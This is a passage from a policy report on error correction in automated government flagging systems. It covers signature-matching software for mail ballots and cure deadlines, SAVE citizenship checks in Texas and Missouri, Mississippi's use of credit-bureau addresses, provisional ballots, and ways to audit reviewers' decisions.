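A high reversal rate, like those in Michigan's unemployment fraud cases, may also partly reflect who asked for a review, because people with strong evidence have more reason to contest a decision. Agreement rates are similarly hard to interpret. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, although agreeing with the AI when it is right is not bias.

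An agency can measure c and o directly with planted test cases. It prepares fictitious files, some wrongly flagged and some correctly flagged, and mixes them unmarked into reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers overturn 80 of 100 wrong flags, the agency can estimate c at 80%, give or take about eight points. The wrong flags should include both misapplied rules and typing errors, because the emissions experiment found very different catch rates for the two.

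Test cases may also keep reviewers alert. In an experiment on AI agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people were more likely to notice a hidden defect right after a visible failure. The effect faded once they saw a correct result, so an agency would do better to spread its test cases through the year than to run them all in one week. The main weakness of test cases is that fictitious files may be easier to judge than real ones, or easy to recognize as tests.

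In a blind second reading, a second reviewer decides a real case from the evidence without seeing the software's result or the first reviewer's decision. If the second reviewer can see the software's result, it may sway both reviewers in the same way, and their agreement will make the review look better than it is. Worledge and colleagues collected three independent readings of each debt case and adopted the majority view on each requirement. Their readers spent an average of 14 minutes on a case, more than three times as long as the court's staff did.

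Two blind readers can still agree on a wrong answer if the file is wrong, as it was in Nel's case. An audit of uncontested cases deals with this by drawing a random sample of people who did not object and seeking new evidence about each, for example by phoning an employer or requesting a naturalization record.

In the million-claim example, 48,600 flagged people would not object under review on request. If the agency investigated 400 of them, it would find about 326 were honest. It could then estimate that 81% of those who did not object were eligible, with a margin of about four points, and would have good reason to reopen all their cases. The auditors should keep a separate count of people they cannot reach, because treating silence as guilt would repeat the error the audit is meant to detect. Denton County could run a similar audit of the 56 voters it removed after receiving no proof in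 time.

### Carrying a correction through linked systems

A reviewer's decision does not by itself put anything right. Suppose a state agency wrongly finds that Rosa committed unemployment fraud. It stops her benefits, adds a penalty, and reports the debt to the tax authority, which seizes her refund. It also shares the finding with a debt collector and two other benefit programs. When a reviewer clears her, the agency still has to:

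1. Remove the fraud finding from her file and pay the missed benefits.
2. Notify every organization that received the finding, and get confirmation that each has corrected its copy.
3. Return the seized refund and cancel the penalty, along with any interest or collection fees.
4. Correct the record that caused the flag, or ask whoever controls it to do so.
5. Run the software on her case again to make sure that it does not produce the same flag.

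If the finding sits in five databases and each has an independent 90% chance of receiving the correction, the chance that all five receive it is only about 59% (0.9⁵). The agency therefore needs a log of where it sent the finding. Without one, it has to rely on Rosa to discover each uncorrected copy, perhaps when another program refuses her.

The agency may not control step 4, as was true of Denton County in Nel's case. A county in that position could record that the voter had shown a passport and have its software check for such records before sending another letter.

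The note should give a date and a reason, and cover only the question that the reviewer settled. Proof of citizenship can block repeat citizenship flags for many years, but it should not block a flag about a change of address. If an agency exempted Rosa from all future fraud checks, thieves would have a reason to get one claim cleared and then misuse the account.

The correction also has to be made in any data used to train the next version of the software. Beck and colleagues warned that errors accepted by reviewers can enter the training data for later systems. If Rosa's case remains labeled as fraud, the software may learn to flag people like her. The same applies to the 41,580 honest claimants whose flags stayed in place under review on request, since the agency would record each of them as a correctly detected fraud.

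An agency can check whether its corrections took effect and lasted by sampling people whose flags it reversed and looking at their cases again after, say, 60 days. For each person, it would record whether the money had arrived, whether every linked database showed the new decision, and whether the software had flagged them again.

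## Signature checks on mail ballots

Election officials have at most a few weeks to correct a wrongly flagged mail ballot, because they can't add it to the count once results are final. The flag usually concerns a signature. Voters sign the return envelope, and officials in many states compare that signature with one on file to check that the right person voted. Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia did this in 2020, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021). Some states required a witness's signature, either instead of this comparison or in addition to it.

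### From the envelope to the final decision

A county that uses signature software typically handles each ballot in eight steps:

1. Scan: a machine photographs the sealed envelope and reads a barcode that identifies the voter.
2. Comparison: software finds the signature in the image and compares it with one or more signatures on file, often from a driver's license.
3. Score: the software calculates how similar they are, for example on a scale from 0 to 100.
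4. Threshold: the software accepts signatures that score above a level the county has chosen.
5. Human examination: staff look at the remaining signatures and challenge those that do not seem to match.
6. Notice: the county tells the voter about the problem by mail, phone, email or text.
7. Cure: the voter confirms that the ballot is theirs, usually by signing a form or giving an identification number.
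8. Final decision: officials accept or reject the ballot before they certify the results.

In a county without software, staff examine every envelope. Whether or not a county uses software, the envelope stays sealed until officials accept the signature. This protects the voter by keeping the ballot available while they respond.

The score measures similarity, so a score of 40 does not mean there is a 40% chance that the voter signed. A voter who recently broke a wrist could score 15 with a genuine signature.

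### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a county receives 500,000 envelopes signed by the right voters. The software scores 5,000 of the signatures below 20, 45,000 between 20 and 40, and 100,000 between 40 and 60. Staff take 30 seconds to examine a signature and would wrongly challenge 500 in each of these three groups. Voters cure 60% of all challenges. In this invented example, the staff's workload and the number of valid ballots rejected depend heavily on what the county lets the software do.

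| What the software does | Signatures staff examine | Staff hours | Genuine signatures challenged | Valid votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges everything below 40 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Challenges below 20, leaves 20 to 40 to staff | 45,000 | 375 | 5,500 | 2,200 |
| Accepts from 40, leaves the rest to staff | 50,000 | 417 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Accepts from 60, leaves the rest to staff | 150,000 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 600 |

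Letting the software challenge the 5,000 lowest-scoring signatures by itself would save 42 hours of work, but 1,800 eligible people would lose their votes.

Raising the acceptance threshold from 40 to 60 also helps catch envelopes that someone other than the voter signed. Suppose there are also 100 of these, and the software accepts 40 of them at the lower threshold and 15 at the higher one. The higher threshold sends 25 more to staff, who may not notice anything wrong. It also triples the staff's work and causes another 200 eligible voters to lose their votes. A strict threshold is therefore hard to justify where false signatures are rare.

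California allows software to accept a signature but not to reject one. If the software finds no match, an official must examine the signature, presuming at the start that it is the voter's. The official does not need an exact match and must consider innocent explanations for differences, such as haste, a trembling hand or an initial in place of a first name. The county can reject the signature only if two officials agree, beyond a reasonable doubt, that it differs in multiple, significant and obvious ways from every signature in the voter's record. The voter then gets a notice and a chance to fix the problem.

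Under these rules, software cannot reject a ballot by itself. But it determines which signatures people review, so voters whose signatures it scores too low will face more scrutiny than others. To limit automation bias, a county would do better to hide the score from staff until they have decided whether the signature matches.

### What is known about errors

A real county would need its software's error rates to fill in a table like the one above. A vendor's accuracy figure is unverified unless someone independent has tested the product on real envelopes, at the threshold the county uses. Even a verified high figure may mean little, because a program that accepted every signature in the example would be 99.98% accurate but catch no false ones.

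People also misjudge signatures. In a 2001 experiment by Moshe Kam and his colleagues, untrained people declared 26% of genuine signatures false, compared with 7% for professional document examiners. Election staff usually have some training, though far less than professional examiners. They seem to be much more lenient than the untrained participants, at least in Washington State, where counties questioned about 1.2% of ballots from 2020 to 2024 for mismatched signatures.

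*Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* (Allard, Wright and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found signature checks wrongly flag valid signatures more often than they detect fraud. The checks may still be worth doing if they deter people from stealing ballots. But since a mismatch is more likely to be a false alarm than fraud, officials should ask the voter about it rather than treat it as evidence of a crime.

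### How many ballots Washington's voters cured

Almost all voting in Washington is by mail. *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) examined 23.9 million ballots from the state's primary and general elections between 2020 and 2024. Counties challenged 373,868 of them, or 1.6%, because the signature was missing or did not match. Voters or officials cured about 60% of the challenged ballots, leaving roughly 150,000 uncured. The 2025 study counted slightly more challenges, 376,138, and its rates for each election imply that 58% were cured and about 158,000 were not.

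These numbers do not measure how well any software performed, because about a quarter of the challenges concerned envelopes with no signature and the records do not separate decisions by software from decisions by staff. Like the unanswered letters in Denton County, the uncured ballots do not show how many people tried to cheat.

Washington's counties can correct some mistakes without involving the voter. A second employee may review a mismatch before the county sends a notice, and the county can accept the ballot if that person sees a match. Staff can also resolve common mix-ups, such as a couple signing each other's envelopes. In general elections, about 14% of challenged ballots were cured without a notice. Voters cured about half of the rest.

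Everyone else with a challenged ballot gets a letter and a form to sign. Counties must also try to phone voters shortly before certifying the results, and many try sooner and more than once. Since 2023, voters have been able to sign up for text alerts about their ballots. The third and last review is on certification day, when the canvassing board, the county panel that certifies the results, decides on the ballots still unresolved. The board may follow the staff's recommendations, so this review is not necessarily independent.

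The cure rate fell from 60.5% in the 2020 general election to 49% in the 2024 general election. About 31,000 challenged ballots went uncured. Allard and colleagues suggested that people who vote close to election day may not bother to cure a ballot once they think they know who won. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the rate was so much lower in 2024 than in 2020, when voters also knew the likely winner within days.

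*Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 274,278 rejected ballots. This includes ballots returned too late, which voters cannot cure.

### Whose signatures officials question

Young voters in Washington have by far the most trouble with signature checks. The table's first two columns cover primary and general elections from 2020 to 2024, and the last two cover general elections only. The third column includes late ballots.

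| Voters | Ballots challenged | Challenged ballots cured | Ballots rejected for any reason | Ballots rejected for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 25 | 5.2% | 46.9% | 3.4% | 2.56% |
| Aged 26 to 45 | 2.2% | 55.1% | 1.4% | 0.86% |
| Aged 46 to 65 | 1.1% | 63.5% | 0.7% | 0.29% |
| Aged 66 or older | 0.7% | 73.4% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| White | 1.5% | 60.1% | 0.9% | 0.50% |
| Black | 1.8% | 51.5% | 1.3% | 0.79% |
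| Hispanic | 2.2% | 50.7% | 1.5% | 0.96% |
| Asian | 2.0% | 48.6% | 1.5% | 0.94% |

In general elections, counties rejected the youngest voters' ballots for a signature mismatch about 28 times as often as the oldest voters' ballots. Young adults' signatures tend to change, and the one on file is usually from a driver's license, which they may have signed as teenagers. Young voters also have fewer signatures on record, and neither a person nor a program can tell from a single example how much a voter's handwriting normally varies. Some Washington counties now invite voters to send in an updated signature, which could prevent a challenge.

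Washington doesn't record voters' race, so Allard and colleagues estimated it from surnames and neighborhoods. This method is fairly reliable for large groups but could not produce figures for Native American voters. The comparisons also don't adjust for age, which would account for part of the gap if Hispanic and Asian voters are younger on average than white voters.

Ballots from Hispanic voters were challenged more often than ballots from white voters and cured less often. About 1.1% of ballots from Hispanic voters were challenged and never cured, compared with 0.6% for white voters. If Hispanic voters had cured their ballots at the same rate as white voters, their figure would have been about 0.9%. Better notices could therefore close less than half of this gap, and closing the rest would require fewer mistaken challenges.

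The effects of changed names and disabilities are harder to study. Voters who listed their gender as "other" had 2.05% of their general-election ballots rejected for a mismatch, compared with 0.48% for women and 0.66% for men. This fits evidence that people's signatures may change when they change gender, although these voters may also be younger than average. Women are more likely than men to change their surname when they marry, yet counties challenged their ballots slightly less often, so marriage does not seem to be a major cause of mismatches overall. The data do not show which voters have a disability.

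Voters who expect their signatures not to match can often avoid the comparison by voting in person. That is a poor alternative for people whose illness makes both traveling and writing difficult.

### How long voters have to respond

The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project found that in 2020, 29 states and the District of Columbia let voters correct missing signatures, mismatched signatures or both. Texas, Arkansas, South Dakota and Tennessee rejected ballots for signature problems without giving voters that chance.

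A cure period helps voters only if they are notified early in the period. After the November 2024 election, Arizona gave voters until 5 p.m. on the fifth day, a Sunday, to cure a signature mismatch. Many voters in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, drop off their mail ballots on election day, so staff can't start checking those signatures until the cure period is about to begin. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Campaign Legal Center, officials across Arizona still had more than 250,000 ballots to verify two days before the deadline, most of them in Maricopa.

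The two groups asked the Arizona Supreme Court for more time. The court refused on the day of the deadline because it had no evidence that any voter had been denied a reasonable effort to help them cure a ballot. No county that responded had reported a problem with giving notice in time. The groups had good reason to worry, but they asked the court to act before anyone could show which voters had been harmed. A better rule would count each voter's time to cure a ballot from when the county sends the notice, as long as enough days remained before certification.

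### What courts have required

Several federal judges have ruled that a state cannot reject a ballot for a mismatched signature without telling the voter and letting them respond. In *Saucedo v. Gardner* (2018), a judge struck down New Hampshire's procedure, under which local officials compared the signature on the envelope with the one on the voter's application. The officials did not have to be trained in comparing handwriting, and their decision was final. One plaintiff, Mary Saucedo, was in her nineties and legally blind.

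The judge applied the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The right to vote was important, and nobody could restore a lost vote after the election. Untrained people comparing signatures were likely to make mistakes that voters could easily have cleared up. The state already contacted some voters about problems with their applications, so notifying a few hundred more would add little burden.

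A federal judge in Georgia ruled similarly the same year in *Martin v. Kemp*, as did another in Indiana in 2020. In Florida, a judge ruled in 2016 that the state could not let voters cure a missing signature but not a mismatched one. Florida then let voters cure both, but only until the day before the election. Because ballots could arrive until the polls closed, a voter could return one on time and learn of the problem too late to fix it. After the 2018 election, a judge gave affected voters two more days, and a federal appeals court declined to block the order.

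Other courts have been less sympathetic. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, blocked an order that would have required Texas to offer a cure. It reasoned that the voters had no protected liberty or property interest in voting by mail, so *Mathews* did not apply. It also thought the state's interest in preventing fraud would probably justify the procedure. Two years later the court threw out the trial judge's ruling, but on the ground that the plaintiffs could not sue the secretary of state over the procedure.

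The Fifth Circuit's distinction between voting and voting by mail is weak once a voter has returned a mail ballot. A voter who learns after election day that the ballot was rejected can no longer go to a polling place, so the rejection prevents them from voting in that election.

Some rulings against voters concerned problems other than mismatched signatures. The Ninth Circuit upheld Arizona's shorter deadline for fixing a missing signature, partly because signing an envelope is easy. A missing signature is the voter's oversight, whereas a voter with a mismatch may have followed every instruction. In 2020 Pennsylvania's highest court held that counties did not have to let voters correct mistakes on the envelope, though it later ruled that counties could not reject ballots based on signature comparisons.

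Washington's highest court upheld signature checks in 2025, relying on the state's increasingly generous cure process. Together with the New Hampshire ruling, the decision suggests that a cure process protects voters and also makes signature checks more likely to survive a court challenge.

In 2021, Texas lawmakers created a cure process for mail ballots and required voters to provide an identification number that matched their record. Officials rejected about one in eight mail ballots in the March 2022 primary. Checking a number instead of handwriting removes a subjective judgment, but it relies on another record that can be wrong or incomplete.

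### Mississippi's deleted rule

Until October 2020, Mississippi officials threw out absentee ballots with mismatched signatures without telling the voter, Mississippi Free Press reported. Civil rights groups had sued that August. Secretary of State Michael Watson, a Republican, responded with a rule that let voters correct a mismatch, and the plaintiffs dropped the case.

Under the fourth chapter of the Mississippi Secretary of State's *Absentee Voting*, people, not software, compared the signature on the voter's application with the one across the flap of the envelope. They rejected the ballot only if the two were clearly different "beyond any doubt". The county then had one business day after the election to notify the voter, by phone first if it had a number. The voter could return a form with a driver's license number or the last four digits of a Social Security number by noon on the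 tenth day after the election. The voter did not need a new signature that matched the old one, so this cure was easier in one respect than Washington's.

In August 2026, Watson's office deleted the whole fourth chapter through a temporary rule, according to *Confusion over Mississippi mail ballot curing rule puts votes at risk* (Saksa, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed that the temporary rule was in effect and that there were "no steps for curing a mail-in". The old rule's text is public, but the account of its deletion, including the spokesperson's confirmation, comes from Democracy Docket. The news site disclosed that its founder, Marc Elias, also heads a law firm that was working for the Democratic side in that year's US Senate race in Mississippi.

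A week after the election, the race was still too close to call. With 98% of the votes counted, the Democrat Scott Colom led the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith by 3,037 votes (Shoaib and Radcliffe, 2026, *Mississippi Senate ballots rejected over poll worker errors*). Saksa did not report how many mail ballots officials had rejected over signatures, so the deletion's effect on the margin is unknown. The number may have been small, because Mississippi lets people vote absentee only for certain reasons, such as disability or travel. The state's decision to mark many voters as inactive affected the count separately.

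The deletion also confused people who were trying to help voters. The old rule was still on the secretary of state's website after the election, and civil rights groups were using it to tell voters how to cure their ballots. On November 10, Watson himself posted that voters could cure a mismatched signature, then removed the post within 30 minutes (Hausmann, 2026, *Mississippi's top election official posts, then deletes, incorrect information*, Democracy Docket). A voter who followed the published instructions and returned the form on time could still have had their ballot rejected.

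A voter whose mail ballot was rejected could still have a provisional ballot counted instead, but only by casting it in person on election day. Officials do not start checking mail ballots until the polls open that day, and they no longer had to notify anyone of a mismatch, so voters would have had to guess that their signature would fail. Those who were traveling or too ill to leave home could not have cast a provisional ballot at all.

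The plaintiffs had dropped their 2020 lawsuit in return for the rule, so no court order required Mississippi to keep it. Anyone who wants to restore the cure through a federal lawsuit would have to file a new one in the circuit that sided with Texas.

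## Voter-roll matching and provisional ballots

Election officials compare the voter roll with other lists to find people who have died, moved or registered twice, or who are not citizens. These comparisons can affect anyone who is registered, unlike signature checks, which affect people who vote by mail. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, treats moving and citizenship as different problems because voters move often, while audits have found very few noncitizens on the rolls. With equally good data, a list of possible noncitizens will therefore include a larger share of people flagged by mistake than a list of possible movers.

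### How software matches records

Matching software searches another list for each person on the voter roll, usually by comparing names, dates of birth and all or part of an identification number. If it compares too few fields, it will sometimes match the records of two different people by chance. Suppose 1,000 voters in a state have the same name. They form 499,500 pairs, and if their birthdays fall evenly across 60 years, about 23 of those pairs will also share a date of birth. Comparing the last four digits of their Social Security numbers as well would cut the expected number of chance matches to about 0.002.

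Many states once used a program called Crosscheck to find people registered in two places. It matched voters by name and date of birth, so a serious weakness was that it could match different people who happened to share both. Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated in *One Person, One Vote* (2020) that one of Crosscheck's suggested rules for removing voters would have blocked about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

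Comparing more fields makes the software miss more true matches, such as two records for a woman who changed her name when she married. In a citizenship check, a missed record can lead to a voter being flagged because the software found no evidence of citizenship.

Election officials rarely used SAVE before 2025. They had to pay for each search and supply an immigration number that they seldom had, as Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, explained. An investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica, two nonprofit newsrooms, described how the expanded system works:

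1. A state uploads its voters' details, including full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE looks up each person's citizenship in Social Security records.
3. If those records do not show a citizen, it searches other federal databases. These have included passport records since late 2025.
4. If it still finds no sign of citizenship, it flags the voter as a possible noncitizen.

The Department of Homeland Security holds some of the most accurate records, but SAVE could not search them without a person's immigration number, which it could not always find. Nel was flagged because of an outdated record, not a chance match.

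Voters cannot opt out of these searches. States run them without asking for consent, and if people could decline, those with something to hide would do so. Naturalized citizens can reduce their risk of being flagged by asking the Social Security Administration to update their records, though Nel knew of no duty to do so. Voters' other protections apply only after a search flags them. These are a notice, enough time to respond and a provisional ballot for anyone who has not resolved the problem by election day.

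### Texas

Texas took more than nine months to tell counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship it could confirm from its own files. Most of the later dates come from emails and a recording that The Texas Tribune obtained.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The state announced 2,724 flags among more than 18 million registrations. Counties began mailing notices that gave voters 30 days to prove their citizenship. |
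| From late 2025 | Counties canceled the registrations of many people who did not answer. |
| March 2026 | Voting rights groups and some voters sued the state for not checking driver's license records first. |
| May 4 | The Secretary of State's office asked the Department of Public Safety, which issues licenses, to check the 2,724 names. |
| June 16 | The department finished. |
| July 29 | The state told counties to reinstate voters whose proof of citizenship was in the license files. |
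| September 15 | The state announced that at least 578 of the flagged voters were citizens. |

The Department of Public Safety took 43 days to check the list against state records, longer than the state gave voters to find their own documents. The instruction to reinstate people came another 43 days later, in July, after Texas had held its primary and runoff elections. It was still a better remedy than reinstatement on proof of citizenship, because it required nothing from the voter.

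A spokesperson for the Secretary of State said the office had not reviewed the flags before sending them out because it was not an investigative agency. The office also gave counties little guidance. Some mailed notices immediately, while others waited. The clerk in Anderson County gave people extra chances to respond, partly because she did not want to remove a citizen and look "stupid". So whether people lost their registration for not answering a notice depended on where they lived.

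Of the people flagged, 21% were confirmed citizens. Texas referred 117 cases for investigation, about one for every 154,000 registrations. State and federal officials announced charges against seven people (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*). About 2,000 flagged people were neither confirmed as citizens nor referred for investigation. They could include noncitizens who registered but never voted, and citizens who had not yet proved their citizenship.

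### Missouri and the multi-state study

Missouri's first search was narrower, covering about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to doubt. In November 2025, though, the state sent counties lists of flagged voters and told them to temporarily bar those people from voting while it checked the results. Flagged voters thus lost their interim protection before they could respond.

Local officials soon recognized people on the lists. Brianna Lennon, the Boone County clerk, found a man her staff had helped register at his naturalization ceremony. The St. Louis city election board followed its attorney's advice not to change its voters' status. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House, saying there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

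In January 2026 Missouri sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters SAVE had wrongly flagged. Boone County's list fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133. Federal officials had improved their searches and added passport data. Missouri planned to give the people still on the lists 90 days to prove their citizenship, compared with the 30 days Texas had allowed.

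The estimate that 22% of flagged voters were citizens comes from a broader Bipartisan Policy Center study published in December 2026. SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). At those rates, a search of a million voters would produce about 180 flags, including about 40 citizens. The 22% figure came from four jurisdictions with detailed data, and the researchers thought the true rate was probably higher. They concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the sole judge of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*).

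The center suggested that Congress adapt another system that the Social Security Administration already uses to verify new voters' Social Security numbers. That would give citizenship checks a firmer legal basis, but it would fix outdated entries like Nel's only if the agency also updated its records when people became citizens.

### The case for using SAVE

Officials who defend SAVE argue that it flags few voters and that later checks, including the notices, catch its mistakes. Brian Broderick, who leads the federal division that runs SAVE, said states were responsible for deciding what to do when it could not verify someone. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said no system was completely accurate. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project told The Washington Times (2026) that she was happy with 98% accuracy "for a government program".

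Voter-roll checks have found few noncitizens. Friedman and Orey reported that Utah checked more than 2 million records in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. Officials can easily check a list that short before sending any letters. At half an hour per name, one employee could have looked up all 2,724 Texans in about 182 working days, and nine employees could have done it in a month.

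The evidence on notices is less favorable. By February 2026, 97 Texas counties had given reporters data from their notices or their own checks of license records, and just over 5% of flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. After the state checked the whole list against license records, the figure was 21%. The earlier figure covers fewer counties and an earlier stage, but the gap suggests that notices alone fail to identify many citizens. In December 2025, Travis County officials knew that 11 of the county's 97 flagged voters had proved their citizenship to the Department of Public Safety. By May, the county put the number at 65.

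Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, wrote to the federal government in April to make sure it was using the most accurate data, according to *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool* (Contreras, 2026). Her elections director later said that most of the SAVE data agreed with the state's license records.

Broderick said that voters whom SAVE identifies as noncitizens are also referred to the Department of Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation. A county can restore a voter's registration, but it does not control the referral.

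### What the Supreme Court allowed

A federal judge blocked the expanded version of SAVE in June 2026, and an appeals court refused to lift the order on September 4. The appeals court pointed to two naturalized citizens whose Social Security records still listed them as noncitizens, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*.

On September 25 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the expanded system operate for now, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). The majority thought the federal government would suffer irreparable harm if it could not help states administer the midterm elections. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the harm of burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters was greater. The Court did not decide whether the expansion was legal.

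The Supreme Court's decision came too late for most bulk removals before the November election. Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, states must finish any systematic program for removing ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election, so the cutoff for the November 3 election was August 5. *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (Hutzler, 2026) reported that states could still use SAVE to examine individual voters, and that the legal scholar Rick Hasen warned that a few might attempt mass removals anyway.

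The scope of the 90-day rule depends on what "systematic" means. A state might search its whole roll with software, have a clerk open each flagged file, and argue that every removal was an individual decision. If courts accepted that, the rule would do little to stop late removals based on bulk searches. A separate case on the rule is pending before the Supreme Court.

### Mississippi's use of credit-bureau addresses

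Mississippi used matching mainly to look for voters who had moved. A 2024 law, House Bill 1310, let election officials rely on any source of "reliable information". The next year, Secretary of State Michael Watson's office authorized counties to use addresses from the credit bureau Experian. *Mississippi’s outlier election laws face new scrutiny after tight U.S. Senate race* (Nguyen and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that his office promised "a new level of reliable data" but had accepted disclaimers that the data might not be accurate. Mississippi had sued Experian in 2014 over inaccurate credit files. Experian denied the allegations, and in 2016 it and two other credit bureaus agreed to pay the state $7 million.

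Even an accurate credit file may show where someone receives bills instead of where they live. A student's card statements might go to her parents' house, for example, while she is properly registered near her college.

West Virginia, Maryland and Montana have also used Experian's data, but they mail voters a notice and let them confirm their address before making them inactive. Mississippi law, by contrast, can restrict a voter based on an unverified report. A notice may still not reach the voter. A letter sent to the address in the credit file will go to a stranger if that address is wrong, and one sent to the old address may never reach a voter who has moved.

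Inactive voters in Mississippi who go to the polls have to use an affidavit ballot, the state's name for a provisional ballot. Mississippi Today found that data errors had made some properly registered voters inactive.

After the November 2026 election, Watson told critics that county election commissioners were legally responsible for verifying the information. "I cannot make an election commissioner do his or her job," he said on a radio show. He may be right about the legal duty, but his office had chosen the data, approved its use statewide and advertised it as reliable, which gave counties a reason to trust it. The office was also better placed than 82 counties to test a sample of the addresses first.

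On November 9, Democrat Scott Colom led Mississippi's Senate race by about 2,500 votes, and the state had processed more than 15,000 affidavit ballots and accepted about 76% of them, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Mississippi race could hinge on affidavit ballots*. That partial count implies roughly 3,600 rejections, more than Colom's lead. Colom went on to win.

Results varied widely by county. Hinds County, which includes most of Jackson, accepted 817 affidavit ballots and rejected 1,609 (Marion, 2026, *Hinds County Accepts 817 Affidavit Ballots, Rejects 1,609; Count Still Ongoing*). Its rejection rate of 66% was almost three times the statewide rate two days earlier. These totals cannot show how many eligible voters the address checks disenfranchised. Some of the ballots presumably came from people who were not registered, and the totals do not separate voters affected by Experian's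 data from those with other problems.

### What federal law guarantees

Federal law gives more protection to voters suspected of having moved than to those suspected of not being citizens. Under the National Voter Registration Act, before removing a voter it believes has moved away, a state must get written confirmation or send a forwardable notice with a prepaid reply card. If the voter does not answer, the state must wait until two federal general elections have passed without the person voting. Someone who ignored a notice in late 2025 would stay on the roll until after the November 2028 election. The waiting period does not apply to suspected noncitizens, so Texas could cancel their registrations after 30 days.

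The act also covers voters whose records wrongly show a move. If they affirm at their polling place that they still live at the registered address, officials must let them vote there. Nguyen and Nissenbaum reported that Mississippi's law appears to conflict with Justice Department guidance on the act, and Ben Hovland, a Democratic former chairman of the US Election Assistance Commission, expected a court to decide. Officials can reject an affidavit ballot for reasons that would never arise with an ordinary ballot, though the state could argue that casting one is still a way of voting.

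The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created a national right to a provisional ballot in federal elections for voters who say they are registered and eligible, but whose names are missing from the list or whom an official considers ineligible. The voter signs a written statement and votes, and officials must count the ballot if they find the voter eligible under state law. The voter can then find out for free whether the ballot counted and, if not, why.

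In the 2016 general election, Americans cast about 2.5 million provisional ballots, and officials counted roughly seven in ten, in full or in part.

### Where provisional ballots fail

Federal law guarantees the right to cast a provisional ballot, but state law largely determines whether it counts. If officials check eligibility against the same record that caused the flag, they may repeat the error. A naturalized citizen removed from the rolls in Texas needs proof of citizenship, so if they learn of the problem at the polls and have only an expired passport, their ballot may still not count. Searching license records before election day therefore helps more than a provisional ballot.

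Missing paperwork can cause the same trouble. In September 2026, Texas discovered that its Department of Public Safety had failed to send an unknown number of voter registration applications to counties (Contreras, 2026, *Error means unknown number of Texas voter registrations haven’t been processed yet*). A provisional ballot could help those applicants only if officials looked beyond the incomplete roll and found the original application.

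Election officials can also reject a provisional ballot because the voter cast it in the wrong precinct. Some states reject the whole ballot, while others count the votes in contests that the voter could have voted in at the right location. Rejecting votes in statewide races is hard to justify, because a voter's precinct does not affect their right to vote for senator.

A poll worker's mistake can also invalidate a voter's ballot. In Mississippi, a poll worker must initial an affidavit ballot and sign its envelope. Shoaib and Radcliffe reported that Brandon Presley, a former Democratic candidate for governor, said officials were throwing out ballots in 2026 because workers had signed the envelopes but forgotten the initials. Presley argued that the signed envelope showed that a poll worker had issued the ballot. A state could accept that as proof unless there were signs of tampering.

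Provisional ballots don't help people who stay home because they think they have lost the right to vote. They also take longer to issue than ordinary ballots, which can slow the line for everyone else.

### When equipment fails at the polls

A polling place needs a different backup when its equipment stops working, because the voters' eligibility is not in doubt. Many polling places check people in with electronic poll books, tablets or laptops that hold the voter list, and the usual backup is a printed copy. In November 2016, poll books in Durham County, North Carolina, wrongly showed some people as having already voted because of faulty data. The county switched to paper lists, and the state extended voting hours at several precincts.

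Checking voters in on paper keeps voting going but can slow it down. Suppose a polling place has three check-in stations, each handling 60 voters an hour with tablets or 30 with paper. If 120 voters arrive each hour, the tablets can keep up, but after two hours on paper there are 60 people in line, and the last of them waits 40 minutes. A manager could avoid this by training extra workers and splitting the printed list among them alphabetically.

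Printed lists work less well where people can vote at any location in the county, because a worker with a paper list cannot see whether someone has already voted elsewhere. Officials may have to issue provisional ballots until the connection returns.

If voting machines fail, poll workers can give registered voters emergency paper ballots to mark by hand. Officials do not have to investigate those voters' eligibility later, so handing out provisional ballots instead creates unnecessary work and risks the rejection of valid votes. Before the 2008 election, a federal judge ordered Pennsylvania to provide emergency ballots once half the machines in a precinct had failed. The state had planned to wait until all of them had. The Brennan Center, a voting rights group, has recommended stocking enough emergency ballots for two to three hours of peak voting.

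When only the scanner fails, voters can put their marked ballots in a locked box for officials to count later. Maricopa County used these boxes in November 2022, when printers at dozens of voting locations produced ballots too faint for the scanners to read. Voters left about 17,000 ballots in the boxes, and the county counted them at its central office. Some voters distrusted the boxes and preferred to wait or go to another location. Poll workers could reduce that distrust by explaining who would collect the ballots and how voters could confirm that the county had received them.

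## Fraud detection in unemployment and private insurance

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) from October 2013 to August 2015 to find and punish benefit fraud, in most cases without human review. Some of the people accused waited years for the state to clear them, whereas officials must settle disputed ballots within weeks.

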